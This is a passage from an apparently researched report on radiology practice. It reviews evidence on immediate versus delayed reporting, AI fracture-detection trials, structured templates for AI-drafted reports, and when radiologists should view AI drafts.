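As their one independent check, Hardy and colleagues looked for patients who came back to the same NHS trust with the same injury within two weeks. They found seven in each group, and none of the 14 got a new diagnosis. The immediate group is therefore unlikely to have had many hidden misses, although a patient could have gone to another hospital or put up with the pain.

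The readers also made fewer errors when the patient was nearby: four in the immediate group and 13 in the delayed group. With the patient still there, they could ask where it hurt or take another view.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In *Is a radiographer led immediate reporting service for emergency department referrals*, an economic analysis of the same trial, Hardy, Hutton and Snaith (2013) calculated that immediate reporting saved an average of £23.40 per patient. They found no difference between the groups in how much patients' ratings of their own health improved over eight weeks, but an average over 1,500 people could hardly show a benefit to the dozen or so whose diagnosis changed.

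Finding people to read the images immediately is harder. Even during the trial, each of the five hospitals offered immediate reports for only four weeks, two in the daytime and two from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

Another English service let the reporting radiographer discharge the patient. *Assessment of a reporting radiographer-led discharge system for minor injuries* (Henderson, Gray and Booth, 2013) audited 3,129 discharged patients and found missed injuries in 0.2% of those whom radiographers sent home and 2.09% of those who left in the usual way. Within 28 days, 0.4% and 3.27% respectively came back with the same injury. The patients whom radiographers discharged also left more than 20 minutes sooner.

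Those patients were not randomly assigned, though. The radiographers took only people with injuries below the elbow or knee who needed no further medical treatment, and only on weekdays between 9 and 5, so some of the tenfold difference in misses must come from easier cases. The 0.2% is also just one patient out of 497.

Many missed fractures don't change what happens to the patient. Lyburn and Benger (2003), in *What is the effect of reporting all emergency department radiographs?*, followed 11,749 examinations at one emergency department for six months. Staff had called 136 abnormal X-rays normal, and the later radiology report changed the management of 40 of those patients, or about three in ten. If the same share applied to the worked example, about 71 of the 240 undiagnosed patients would need different treatment.

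Late reports also caused some problems. In 39 further cases, the radiologist wrongly disagreed with the emergency staff, and 16 of those patients had extra tests or visits as a result.

### Overnight scans that a trainee reads first

For decades, many hospitals have let clinicians act on trainees' preliminary reports of CT scans done at night. The results give some idea of what happens when a hospital shares unsigned reports and lets patients leave before sign-off.

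How often senior readers correct trainees depends heavily on what researchers count. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) found that consultants in Nottingham disagreed with trainees on 144 of 993 overnight CT and MRI scans. In 56 of those (5.6% of all the scans), the difference could have affected treatment. In four-fifths of the 56, the trainee had missed a finding altogether. Two years later, the patients' notes contained no documented harm from any of the discrepancies, possibly because consultants had reviewed each scan the following morning.

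Recalls are much rarer than disagreements, since many patients are still in hospital when the correction comes and many corrections can wait. At a large hospital in Seoul, staff recalled 759 of 171,419 emergency patients, or 0.4%, after a senior radiologist corrected a trainee's CT or MRI report. Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, traced what happened to 686 of them. The hospital admitted 147, or 21.4%. Adverse outcomes occurred in 41 patients, of whom 40 had a delayed operation and one went to intensive care. None died in hospital within 30 days.

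That is about one adverse outcome for every 4,200 emergency patients. This rate is reassuring about preliminary reports in general, but it does not lessen the harm to a patient whose operation was delayed. Diseases of the digestive system accounted for a disproportionate share of the harm.

Son and colleagues also found that recalled patients needed inpatient care more often when the final report came more than nine hours after the preliminary one (24.4%, compared with 17.2% when it came sooner). The link remained after they adjusted for how critical the finding was and for the type of disease, but the rate of adverse outcomes didn't differ with the delay. The delay may have let some patients get worse, or patients scanned late at night may have been sicker to begin with.

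Most patients have left by the time a corrected report arrives. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) covers 18,185 scans over six months at two emergency departments in Toronto. Emergency doctors were asked to log every corrected report they thought clinically significant. They logged 28, of which 23 were missed findings. In 19 of the 28 cases (68%), the patient had already left. The 68% is below the 80% in the worked example, and it comes mostly from CT scans, where corrections arrive faster than for X-rays. The doctors reached every patient by telephone.

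Busy doctors surely forgot to log some cases, so 28 is a minimum. Some hospitals also can't rely on reaching discharged patients by phone. At Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, about 16% of patients have no stable housing. UCSF's *New Clinical Program* reports that senior radiologists at the hospital used to call back about 2.7% of the patients discharged after a trainee's overnight reading, or one or two a day.

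In July 2022 the San Francisco hospital began having senior radiologists read evening CT and MRI scans on the same night. The average wait for a final reading fell from 30 hours to just over two, and corrections affecting discharged patients fell by 55% compared with the same months a year earlier. The comparison was not randomised, and other things may have changed in that year. But faster readings plausibly explain the drop, because patients are often still in the hospital when a correction arrives within two hours.

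A smaller change at another Toronto hospital produced a smaller gain. In *Clinical impact of extending after-hours radiology coverage for emergency department computed tomography*, Dabbo, Varner and colleagues (2014) compared 12 weeks before and after senior radiologists extended their reading hours. The time to a verified report fell from 29.7 hours to 9.4, and the median time for emergency doctors to resolve discrepancies fell from 20.7 hours to 13.3. Patients spent about as long in the department as before. With 944 scans in the second period, the study was too small to measure recalls or harm.

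This evidence only partly supports letting clinicians act on unsigned AI drafts, because a trainee, unlike the AI, has looked at the scan as a doctor, can answer the telephone and can say how sure she is. The low rate of harm also depends on a senior reader opening the scan within hours, so it supports early release only where there is such a reader.

### When clinicians see the AI output first

Three hospitals have measured what happened after emergency staff began seeing AI marks before the formal report. At all three, a radiologist still read the images later, which allowed the hospitals to count corrections.

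In Leipzig, junior surgical doctors read children's limb X-rays outside normal hours, and senior radiologists review them the next day. For *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) turned on the AI software TechCare every second day. Alternating days is nearly as good as randomising, because the day a child is injured doesn't depend on the study's schedule. But server and network failures made the AI unavailable on about 16 days, which the researchers counted as days without it.

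Albano and colleagues compared the five months before and the five months after the Milan hospital gave its night orthopaedic doctors BoneView. Poitiers University Hospital in France introduced the same product for limb X-rays, and *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Limb Radiographic Fracture Recognition* (Herpe, Nelken and colleagues, 2024) compared the first half of 2020 with the first half of 2021. Radiologists at Poitiers reported on the X-rays one to three days after the patient had left.

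In the table, a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The intervals for Leipzig come from the paper, and those for Milan and Poitiers are calculated from the published counts.

| Hospital and outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig: diagnosis revised next day | 35 of 405 (8.6%) | 15 of 262 (5.7%) | 0.66 (0.37–1.19) |
| Leipzig: treatment changed | 8 of 405 (2.0%) | 1 of 262 (0.4%) | 0.19 (0.02–1.53) |
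| Milan: patient recalled | 31 of 13,813 (0.22%) | 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) | 0.81 (0.48–1.36) |
| Milan: treatment changed | 9 of 13,813 (0.065%) | 7 of 14,842 (0.047%) | 0.72 (0.27–1.94) |
| Poitiers: clinician and radiologist disagreed | 118 of 1,780 (6.6%) | 98 of 1,940 (5.1%) | 0.76 (0.59–0.99) |
| Poitiers: disagreement mattered to the patient | 65 of 1,780 (3.7%) | 53 of 1,940 (2.7%) | 0.75 (0.52–1.07) |

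Two of the papers contain errors that change how their results look. The Milan paper reports that treatment changed for 0.0006% and 0.0005% of patients, but these figures are proportions with a percent sign added. The true percentages are about 0.06% and 0.05%, which are a hundred times higher but still tiny.

The Poitiers paper reports a 17% fall in the number of disagreements, from 118 to 98, but more patients came in the second period, so the rate fell by 24%. Herpe and colleagues also conclude that the AI made no difference to the disagreements that mattered, because these were 55% of all disagreements before and 54% after. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the share would stay at 55% even if AI prevented a quarter of the trivial disagreements and a quarter of the important ones. As a share of patients, the important ones fell by about a quarter, though this drop could be due to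 chance.

All six ratios favour the AI, but five of the six intervals are also consistent with no effect. Together, they make a modest benefit more likely than none. They also suggest that the worked example overstates the benefit. If AI prevented a quarter of the misses instead of 40%, the number of patients going home undiagnosed would fall from 240 to 180, not to 144.

The outcomes include more than missed fractures. A revised diagnosis in Leipzig or a disagreement in Poitiers could also be a fracture that the clinician saw and the radiologist didn't. In Milan, 13 patients with AI and 16 without it came back because the orthopaedic doctor had missed a fracture. None of the treatment changes in Milan involved surgery.

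The radiologists in Milan could see the AI's boxes when they checked the night's X-rays. The boxes could have increased recalls by pointing the radiologists to fractures that the orthopaedic doctor had dismissed, or reduced recalls if the radiologists missed the same fractures as the software. In Poitiers, the first period included France's first pandemic lockdown and the second had three times as many shoulder X-rays, so the patients may also have differed between the two periods.

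Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger trial would be worth the effort, because so few children needed a different treatment. They may be right about a university hospital with specialists on call, where the juniors were correct about nine times in ten without help, but this is a weak reason not to run a larger trial elsewhere. Confirming a fall from 8.6% to 5.7% would take about 1,200 children in each group. Leipzig alone had 1,515 eligible children in six months, although fewer than half took part.

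AI marks saved little time. In Leipzig, patients stayed a median of 2.4 hours with AI and 2.3 hours without it, and junior doctors called a senior colleague about as often either way. In Poitiers, the average stay fell by nine minutes, to 181 minutes.

### A service that lets patients go and checks the next day

At Vestre Viken in Norway, patients with a negative AI result normally go home, and a radiologist checks every X-ray the following day. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, by Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, describes how radiographers send patients with a positive result to the orthopaedic team and keep those with a doubtful result for a radiologist. The trust chose fracture detection as its first use of AI partly because it considered a one-day delay low-risk.

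AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* describes an evaluation of 1,052 examinations from January 2024 at one of the trust's hospitals. The software missed an abnormality in 24 of them. The researchers thought one of those misses, a finger fracture, might have delayed treatment. At that rate, the trust's 35,000 patients would include about 33 such cases, but this estimate rests on one case, and the true figure could be five times as high.

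Radiographers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes before the patient leaves. They overrode it more often when it was wrong (33% of cases) than when it was right (18%), but they still let two-thirds of its errors stand. Most of those errors were false alarms, which keep patients in the department.

### Why the trials have to be so large

The chance of detecting a difference depends mostly on how many bad outcomes occur in a study, not on how many patients it includes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall in a bad outcome, researchers need roughly 200 cases across both groups. The Leipzig study had 50 revised diagnoses, and the Milan study had 58 recalls despite including more than 40 times as many patients. The Poitiers study had 216 disagreements, and its comparison of all disagreements is the only one in the table whose interval does not contain the value for no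 effect.

Rarer outcomes therefore need far more patients, as these calculated sizes show:

| Outcome | Rate without AI | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Revised diagnosis, as in Leipzig | 8.6% | 1,300 |
| Recall, as in the English trial | 0.9% | 12,500 |
| Recall, as in Milan | 0.22% | 52,000 |
| Changed treatment, as in Milan | 0.065% | 181,000 |

Confirming the small fall in Milan, from 0.22% to 0.18%, would require about 176,000 patients in each group. At the hospital's rate of nearly 29,000 patients every ten months, filling both groups would take ten years of night shifts. Hardy and colleagues could detect a difference with only seven recalls because all seven were in one group. Even allowing for the way the trial favoured immediate reporting, it had a much bigger effect on recalls than AI marks seem to have.

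Novak and colleagues are running a trial, SAMURAI-Fracture, that avoids the problem by counting something more common. Four NHS trusts in the Thames Valley, grouped into three clusters, switch the RBfracture software on and off in alternate months for six months. A random draw decided which clusters started with it on. The main outcome is whether a patient has an unnecessary healthcare contact, which includes a return visit or telephone call because of a missed fracture, or a fracture clinic appointment for a bone that wasn't broken.

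Novak and colleagues expect such contacts for 5.5% of patients without AI, and designed the trial to detect a fall to 4.0%. About 3,200 patients in each group would be enough if patients were randomised individually. They plan to include 45,000 in total, presumably because patients at one hospital in the same month share the same staff and face the same icy conditions.

The combined outcome makes the trial feasible but less informative about missed diagnoses at discharge. Unnecessary contacts could fall by a quarter because clinicians sent fewer healthy people to the fracture clinic, even if just as many patients went home with a missed fracture. Unplanned return visits and recalls for missed fractures are secondary outcomes. With about 22,500 patients in each condition, the trial might detect a one-third fall in recalls if they are as common as in the English trial, but not if they are as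 rare as in Milan.

*Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (ISRCTN, 2026), the trial's public registry entry, lists Radiobotics, which makes RBfracture, as the funder. Under the protocol, the statistician who analyses the data won't know which months had AI, which offers some protection against bias. The trial is due to finish on 31 December 2026, and the researchers have not yet published results.

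### The comparison still missing

No published study appears to have compared holding AI drafts with releasing them. The Leipzig, Milan, Poitiers and SAMURAI-Fracture studies all compare AI that clinicians can see with no AI. A hold differs from having no AI because the software still runs and the credentialed reader can see its output.

This difference may not matter for the decision to discharge. A nurse practitioner who can't open a draft is in the same position as one whose hospital never bought the software. So the existing studies are a fair guide to how many more diagnoses are missed at discharge when drafts are held for sign-off, at least for AI marks on bone X-rays.

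These studies are a poor guide to recalls. A radiologist who has the draft might sign sooner, or might find a fracture that both he and the clinician would otherwise have missed. If drafts help radiologists find more fractures, holding them until sign-off could produce more recalls than having no AI, but the extra recalls would benefit patients whose fractures would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The studies also tested boxes drawn around fractures, so they don't measure how much false reassurance a written draft would give.

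A trial that settled the question would use the same drafting software throughout, give credentialed readers the draft in every condition, and vary only what happens before they sign:

- **Draft held.** Emergency clinicians see the plain images and decide as they do now.
- **Draft released.** Emergency clinicians see the unsigned draft as soon as it is ready.
- **Patient held.** The patient stays until a reader has signed, during the hours when the hospital has a reader on duty.

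Hospitals could switch between conditions weekly, in random order. Switching patient by patient would be statistically more efficient, but a doctor who saw drafts for half the patients on a shift might start to read the other half differently.

The main outcome should be false-negative discharges, and researchers would have to look for them equally thoroughly in every study group. A panel that didn't know which group each X-ray came from would reread all those on which the clinician and the final report disagreed, and a random sample of those on which they agreed. Otherwise the group with the most agreement would look the safest, as it may have in the English trial. Researchers would also need to trace return visits to any hospital for perhaps three months.

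In the worked example with a one-quarter reduction, 2.4% of patients go home undiagnosed when drafts are held and 1.8% when drafts are released. To detect that difference, a trial with simple randomisation would need about 9,000 patients in each of those two conditions, or about 64,000 in each with the same allowance for clustering that SAMURAI-Fracture seems to make. Four trusts as busy as those in SAMURAI-Fracture would still see enough patients for both conditions in about 11 months.

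The trial would also have to count how often clinicians act on wrong drafts, which the hold is meant to prevent. For each patient, researchers would record whether the emergency clinician opened the draft, whether the draft was wrong, and whether the clinician acted on the error, for example by putting a cast on an unbroken wrist or ignoring a tender one. A hospital can already estimate part of this with little effort by checking how many of its held drafts would have changed a discharge and in which direction.

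## Report templates for AI drafts

If the AI draft for a wrist X-ray reads "no fracture", the radiologist has nothing specific to check. A report template could replace that sentence with separate entries for the radius, ulna and scaphoid, each of which the radiologist must confirm before signing. People who want to keep sign-off but redesign it hope that such templates will make radiologists look at the image again, where they might catch omissions they overlook in prose.

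### What a template fixes

A template sets what a report must contain and in what order. IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a profile still in development, lists the usual sections: the order, the patient's history, how staff did the scan, comparison with earlier scans, findings, impression, recommendations and signatures. The RSNA offers templates in a library called RadReport. A vocabulary called RadLex supplies standard terms so that radiologists use the same word for the same thing.

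Most of a template's value comes from the fields inside each section. A measurement field holds a number, a unit and a location. A comparison field records the earlier scan and its date, and a follow-up field records an action and an interval. Separate fields for the side of the body and for "present" or "absent" are especially useful, because mistakes in those words can reverse a report's meaning. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked corrections to 78,625 reports by trainees in Basel and found that the four words changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none".

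Software can block sign-off while a required field is empty, but a completed field doesn't prove that anyone thought about it. *Contextual Structured Reporting in Radiology* describes a template for recording that a radiologist told a clinician about a critical finding. With the template, the share of these reports that included the time rose from 2.5% to 100%, apparently because the software filled it in automatically.

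Some templates include a scoring system. In BI-RADS, the scale used for mammograms, category 2 means a finding is benign, and category 3 means it is probably benign but needs an early repeat scan. The category ties the description to the follow-up advice, so a mismatch is easier to notice. Whether the two match can still be a matter of opinion. In one example from *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), a language model flagged a trainee's category for a cyst, but the senior radiologist agreed with the trainee.

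Templates can also calculate scores. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues tested four templates for thyroid ultrasound, where radiologists add up points for a lump's suspicious features to assign it a category. Radiologists made the fewest errors with the template that added the points and chose the category automatically.

### Where templates have helped, and where they haven't

Radiologists were arguing about templates long before AI could draft reports, and the evidence for them is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies, only one of which was randomised. In that trial, brain MRI reports that readers built by clicking through menus were no more accurate, complete or clear than free-text reports. Most of the other studies favoured templates, but many of the departments had first agreed on what a good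 report should say, which might have improved the reports without any template.

Two studies by overlapping teams in the United States are more relevant to missed findings. In *Efficacy of a Checklist-Style Structured Radiology Reporting Template in Reducing Resident Misses*, Lin, Powell and Kagetsu (2014) had trainees use a checklist template for CT scans of the neck. With the template, trainees missed fewer abnormalities other than fractures, but just as many fractures. This is probably because everyone who reads a neck CT after an accident already looks for fractures, so the template only reminded trainees to check for other abnormalities. If so, a field labelled "radius" wouldn't help much in the case of the woman's wrist, because her radiologist would look at the radius anyway.

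Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues tried a similar checklist for CT scans of the face and found no improvement in accuracy. In one of two groups of trainees, the rate of undetected abnormalities rose from 16% to 27% after the checklist was introduced, according to AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents*. Many trainees hardly used the checklist, so it may not have caused the rise. But a form can plausibly distract people from the image, particularly if they didn't design it and don't like it.

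Templates help most with completeness. In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, structured reports scored 72.4% for completeness and 77.3% for accuracy, while free-text reports scored 20.5% and 12.5%. Seven out of eight free-text statements are unlikely to have been wrong, so the scoring probably counted omissions as inaccuracies.

The effect of templates on reporting speed varies. Templates for urgent spine MRI cut the wait for a trainee's preliminary report from 54 to 47 minutes without changing how often trainees detected pressure on the spinal cord, according to Radiology Business' *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times*. For CT scans of the leg arteries, *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality* found no clear difference in total reporting time, but senior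 radiologists reviewed and edited trainees' structured drafts faster than their prose drafts. This is the closest of these comparisons to reviewing an AI draft, because the senior radiologists were checking text someone else had written. The study didn't test whether the faster reviews caught as many mistakes.

### Marking what the software wrote

A template for AI drafts also has to show where each statement came from. This is easy while the radiologist is editing. The tool that Pellegrini and colleagues tested shows its suggestions in pale grey, and the radiologist presses Tab to accept one or types over it. The tool hides suggestions when the model's confidence is below 50%. Pellegrini and colleagues also found that the suggestions depended on what the radiologist had already typed as well as on the X-ray. A radiologist who starts a sentence about infection might therefore get a suggestion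 that agrees with her mainly because of what she typed.

AI involvement is marked less precisely after sign-off. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to labelling health data, requires a code on any record that AI has influenced. The code is the same whether AI wrote the whole report or one word of it, and it doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output. A hospital can also label individual elements and keep a separate record of which model ran and who verified the result, but both are optional. The required code alone would be little help in investigating a missed fracture, because nearly every report would carry it in a hospital that uses AI drafts.

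Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose a system with finer labels, so that a radiologist could tell an AI's outline of a tumour from a measurement that a sonographer entered or a comparison that software extracted from an old report. These deserve different amounts of trust but look alike in the finished prose. The design is untested, and radiologists might learn to ignore the labels.

### Links from statements to images

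The same proposal centres on linking each important statement to its evidence. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's example, a CT report describes a stable 7 mm nodule in the right lung. The sentence links to image 142 in the current scan, to image 138 in the scan from the previous November, and to both measurements. A radiologist who doubts the word "stable" can open the two images side by side instead of scrolling through hundreds.

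According to IHE's *AI Results*, AI output can already include locations, outlines, measurements, references to particular images and an identifier for tracking one tumour from scan to scan. A drafting model that produces only text provides none of these unless its maker adds them.

A link from a statement to an image makes a false statement quicker to check, but it can also make the statement look better supported than it is. For example, if a draft reports a nodule and links to image 142, that image might show a blood vessel, which can look very like a nodule in cross-section.

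Kazemzadeh and Naderi note that a normal statement, such as "no pleural effusion", may have no object in the image to link to. Its support has to come from the template's default wording, consistency checks and the radiologist's own review. The links therefore support the findings that the software reported better than they support normal statements, which can conceal a missed finding. In their list of possible failures, the remedies for an invented finding include required evidence and automatic warnings. For an omitted finding, the remedies are reviewing the full set of images, testing the software and monitoring discrepancies.

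### "Not seen" and "not assessed"

A report that doesn't mention the ribs could mean that they look normal or that nobody checked. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* cites a study in which half of the clinicians believed that if a report didn't mention an organ, the radiologist hadn't looked at it.

AI makes the ambiguity worse because each algorithm has its own short list of findings. In an example from IHE's *AIR Datasets and Root Results*, software examines a CT scan for lung nodules and pneumonia and produces more than 40 results, but the hospital hasn't run the algorithm for calcium in the heart's arteries. A language model that turns those results into prose could easily add "no coronary calcification", because radiologists' reports often contain phrases like that. A template can prevent this by giving every field at least three options: present,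 not seen and not assessed. The software could fill in "not assessed" for any abnormality that isn't on its supplier's list of what it looks for.

The default entry in each field matters too. In the template that Khoobi and colleagues used for their eye-tracking study, every finding started as "none" or "normal", so a reader who skipped a field reported a normal result. Starting each field as "not assessed" would be safer because skipped fields would be visible. But it would add clicks to every normal scan, and a tired radiologist might start clicking "not seen" for every field.

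### Confirming findings one at a time

The quickest way to use a draft is to accept all of it and correct what looks wrong. Radiologists using the CT model that Myronenko and colleagues tested could do this by copying the structured report and editing it.

The alternative is to make the radiologist decide on each finding. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the university hospital in Mainz that transfers findings from chest X-ray software into a template. The radiologist clicks "add to final report" or "reject AI finding" for each one, and can first change its location or probability. She can also add findings the software missed. Only radiologists see the software's marks, and other clinicians get the finished report.

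Three trainees reported 60 chest X-rays in total, 20 with free text, 20 with an empty template and 20 with a prefilled one. They could see the AI's marks every time.

| | Free text | Empty template | Prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reporting time | About 86 seconds | About 86 seconds | 66.8 seconds |
| Correctness (out of 5) | 3.15 | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 3.18 | 4.41 | 4.51 |

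Each trainee used all three methods, on different X-rays, and together the trainees covered all 60 X-rays with each method. The template improved report quality, and prefilling it made reporting faster but didn't clearly improve quality further. The two radiologists who scored the reports could presumably tell prose from a template, which may have influenced them. Jorg and colleagues measured the overall quality of the reports, not how many of the software's false findings the trainees rejected, so the trial doesn't show whether clicking on each finding makes people check it.

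Accepting or rejecting each statement separately can mean many decisions per report. The software in Mainz marked 294 findings on the 60 X-rays, or about five on each. In the study by Pellegrini and colleagues, radiologists made about ten accept-or-reject decisions per report and saved an average of 7.8% of their writing time, which could have been due to chance. The radiologist who accepted the fewest suggestions took slightly longer with the software than without it. A CT draft could contain thirty statements or more, and a radiologist who has to click on each one may soon stop reading them. One compromise would be to require separate decisions for positive findings and for statements that rule out a few dangerous conditions, such as a collapsed lung or a brain bleed, and let the radiologist accept the rest together.

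A hospital could also use the record of each decision to count how many AI findings its radiologists reject. In the proposal that led to its AIRA profile, IHE describes another use, which is sending the radiologist's corrections back to the AI system for analysis.

### Writing the impression last

Clinicians in a hurry may read only the impression. If the software drafts it at the same time as the findings, the radiologist can delete an invented pneumonia from the findings but leave it in the impression. A template can prevent this by keeping the impression empty until the radiologist has confirmed or rejected each finding, then drafting it only from the confirmed ones.

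Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend a slightly weaker rule, that the impression be based on findings that are "confirmed or evidence-linked". Under that wording, a false finding linked to an image could reach the impression before anyone had confirmed it. A hospital that wants the stricter rule should ask for it explicitly. Even under the stricter rule, a missed fracture would not appear in the impression, because the impression can draw only on findings that somebody has already made.

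### Prefilled reports for bedside chest X-rays

The most detailed test of a prefilled template is Khoobi and colleagues' eye-tracking study at University Hospital Aachen. Eight readers reported X-rays of intensive care patients using free text, an empty template and a template that AI had filled in. The four beginners had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays each before the study, and the other four about 4,500 each. At least two weeks passed between sessions.

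The template covered five findings: an enlarged heart, congestion, fluid around the lungs, shadowing, and areas of lung that had lost air. Readers graded the severity of each.

| Average for all eight readers | Free text | Empty template | AI-prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel of experts (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 87% | 90% |
| Specificity | 73% | 67% | 77% |
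| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 18.2 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Time looking at the report | 11.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The template saved more time than the AI did. The empty template took 51 seconds off the average report, and the AI's entries took off another 12. For the more experienced readers, the AI's entries saved only about five seconds, which could be due to chance. Readers typed their free text, so radiologists who dictate would probably save less. In Mainz, the empty template had saved no time.

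Readers spent 68% of their looking time on the X-ray with the prefilled template, compared with 61% with free text. In that sense, Khoobi and colleagues are right to conclude that structured reporting directs attention toward the image. But readers spent less than half as much total time looking at the X-ray with the template.

With the empty template, the beginners' misses fell from 78 to 37, but their false alarms rose from 196 to 291, perhaps because they were tempted to find something for each empty field. When the AI filled in the template, their false alarms fell to 161 and their misses barely changed, at 36. Across all eight readers in this study, prefilling the template mainly reduced false alarms, removing 140 of them and only 18 misses, out of about 2,200 judgements in each session.

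The template also had no field for a collapsed lung or for bones, although the version the hospital uses in practice has both. With both templates, readers tended to look less at structures outside the heart and lungs and at the tops of the lungs, where a small collapse often shows when a patient is upright. The experts' answers covered only the findings in the template, so missing a collapsed lung or a broken rib didn't lower a reader's accuracy score. A hospital that shortens its template to save time could create the same gaps without noticing.

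### One draft in two versions

Suppose a 68-year-old man arrives at an emergency department, breathless after a fall, and has a chest X-ray. The image shows a little fluid at the base of the right lung, a small collapse at the top of the left lung and a broken rib. A fold of skin casts a faint shadow over the base of the left lung. The hospital has no earlier X-ray of him. The case and both drafts are invented. In prose, the AI draft reads:

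> The heart is normal in size. There is a small right pleural effusion, unchanged. Patchy shadowing at the left base suggests infection. There is no collapsed lung. The bones are unremarkable. Impression: left-sided pneumonia with a stable right pleural effusion.

The template version uses the same image analysis, along with the design choices described above.

| Field | Software's entry | Evidence | Radiologist's decision |
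|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier X-ray | None found | Search of the PACS | Waiting |
| Heart size | Normal | Measured width of heart and chest | Waiting |
| Fluid, right | Small; change not assessed | Box at the right base | Waiting |
| Fluid, left | Not seen | No link | Waiting |
| Shadowing, left base | Present | Box at the left base | Waiting |
| Collapsed lung, right | Not seen | No link | Waiting |
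| Collapsed lung, left | Not seen | No link | Waiting |
| Ribs and other bones | Not assessed | Not on the software's list | Required |
| Impression and follow-up | Empty | Confirmed findings only | – |

Three of the draft's errors are now much easier to catch. The word "unchanged" no longer appears, because the comparison field requires a dated earlier X-ray and there isn't one. The bones were described in the prose as unremarkable, although the software never examined them. They now have their own field, which the radiologist must complete herself, and she will probably find the broken rib unless she enters "normal" out of habit. The box at the left base leads her straight to the shadow. If she recognises it as a skin fold and rejects the finding, pneumonia won't appear in the impression and the emergency doctor will have no reason to start antibiotics.

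The collapsed left lung is no easier to spot in the template than in the prose version. Its "not seen" entry looks exactly like the correct one for the right lung, and neither has a link for the radiologist to open. The template also has no field for some findings, such as a tumour behind the heart, so she would report one only if she noticed it without a prompt. If she confirms both lung-collapse entries after a quick glance, the impression will mention the fluid and the rib but omit the collapse. The hospital's records will then show that a radiologist specifically checked the left lung and found no collapse, which nobody could have claimed from the prose version.

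## Checklists, reading order and audits for the reviewing radiologist

In the example of the man who fell, a template made his collapsed left lung no easier to spot than prose did. The radiologist would find it only by searching the lung herself. A hospital can encourage that search by choosing when she sees the AI draft and by giving her a checklist. It can then audit whether she still searches after a thousand good drafts.

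### When to open the draft

The radiologist can study the images and decide what they show before opening the draft to edit it. She can also read with the draft open from the start, or write the whole report herself and then have the AI check for anything she missed.

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls AI a "concurrent reader" if the radiologist can see its results while she reads, and a "second reader" if she turns it on afterwards. If she only checks the software's results, the AI is the "first reader", and the guide noted in 2023 that no product was licensed for this use. A radiologist who looks at the image only to confirm each sentence of a draft is using the AI as a first reader, even if the supplier sold it as an assistant.

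*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of reading order. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. In the table, the rows for right and wrong advice cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

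| | AI shown at once | Own answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Mean time per X-ray | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

Deciding first seems to have made the vets a little better at resisting wrong advice and a little worse at using right advice. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and with only 19 people the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so both groups would have scored higher by copying it.

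The vets who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They avoided some of the AI's mistakes mainly by ignoring it. In the Milan mammography experiment, by contrast, radiologists who had already reached a correct opinion changed it to match wrong advice in about a third of readings. The Milan advice was off by only one step on a graded scale, and such advice is probably easier to accept than a claim that a finding isn't there.

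*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (November 2026) also showed people the AI's answer after they had made a first decision. Judged by the dataset's original labels, the AI led them to correct 184 wrong decisions and change 59 right ones to wrong ones. Judged by a separate standard that radiologists had set, and counting only the 27 unambiguous images, the AI helped 61 times and did harm 40 times. The gain was much smaller, so a hospital should be careful about whose answers it uses to decide whether the AI was right.

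Another weakness of studies that add AI at the end is that the reader also gets a second look at the scan. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) notes this problem in one of its own datasets, in which 35 radiologists reviewed the same 50 cases again with AI. Some of them might have found a missed abnormality on the second look without AI.

Using AI as a final check also tends to take longer. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies of lung nodules on CT, some using software that predates modern AI. Using AI as a second reader added an average of 78 seconds per scan in three studies, although the true effect could range from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. Using it alongside the scan saved 11 seconds in two studies, but the margin of error, about eight minutes either way, is too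 wide for that estimate to be useful. An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, found the same pattern for time. It also found that sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when readers saw the AI's results after their own reading.

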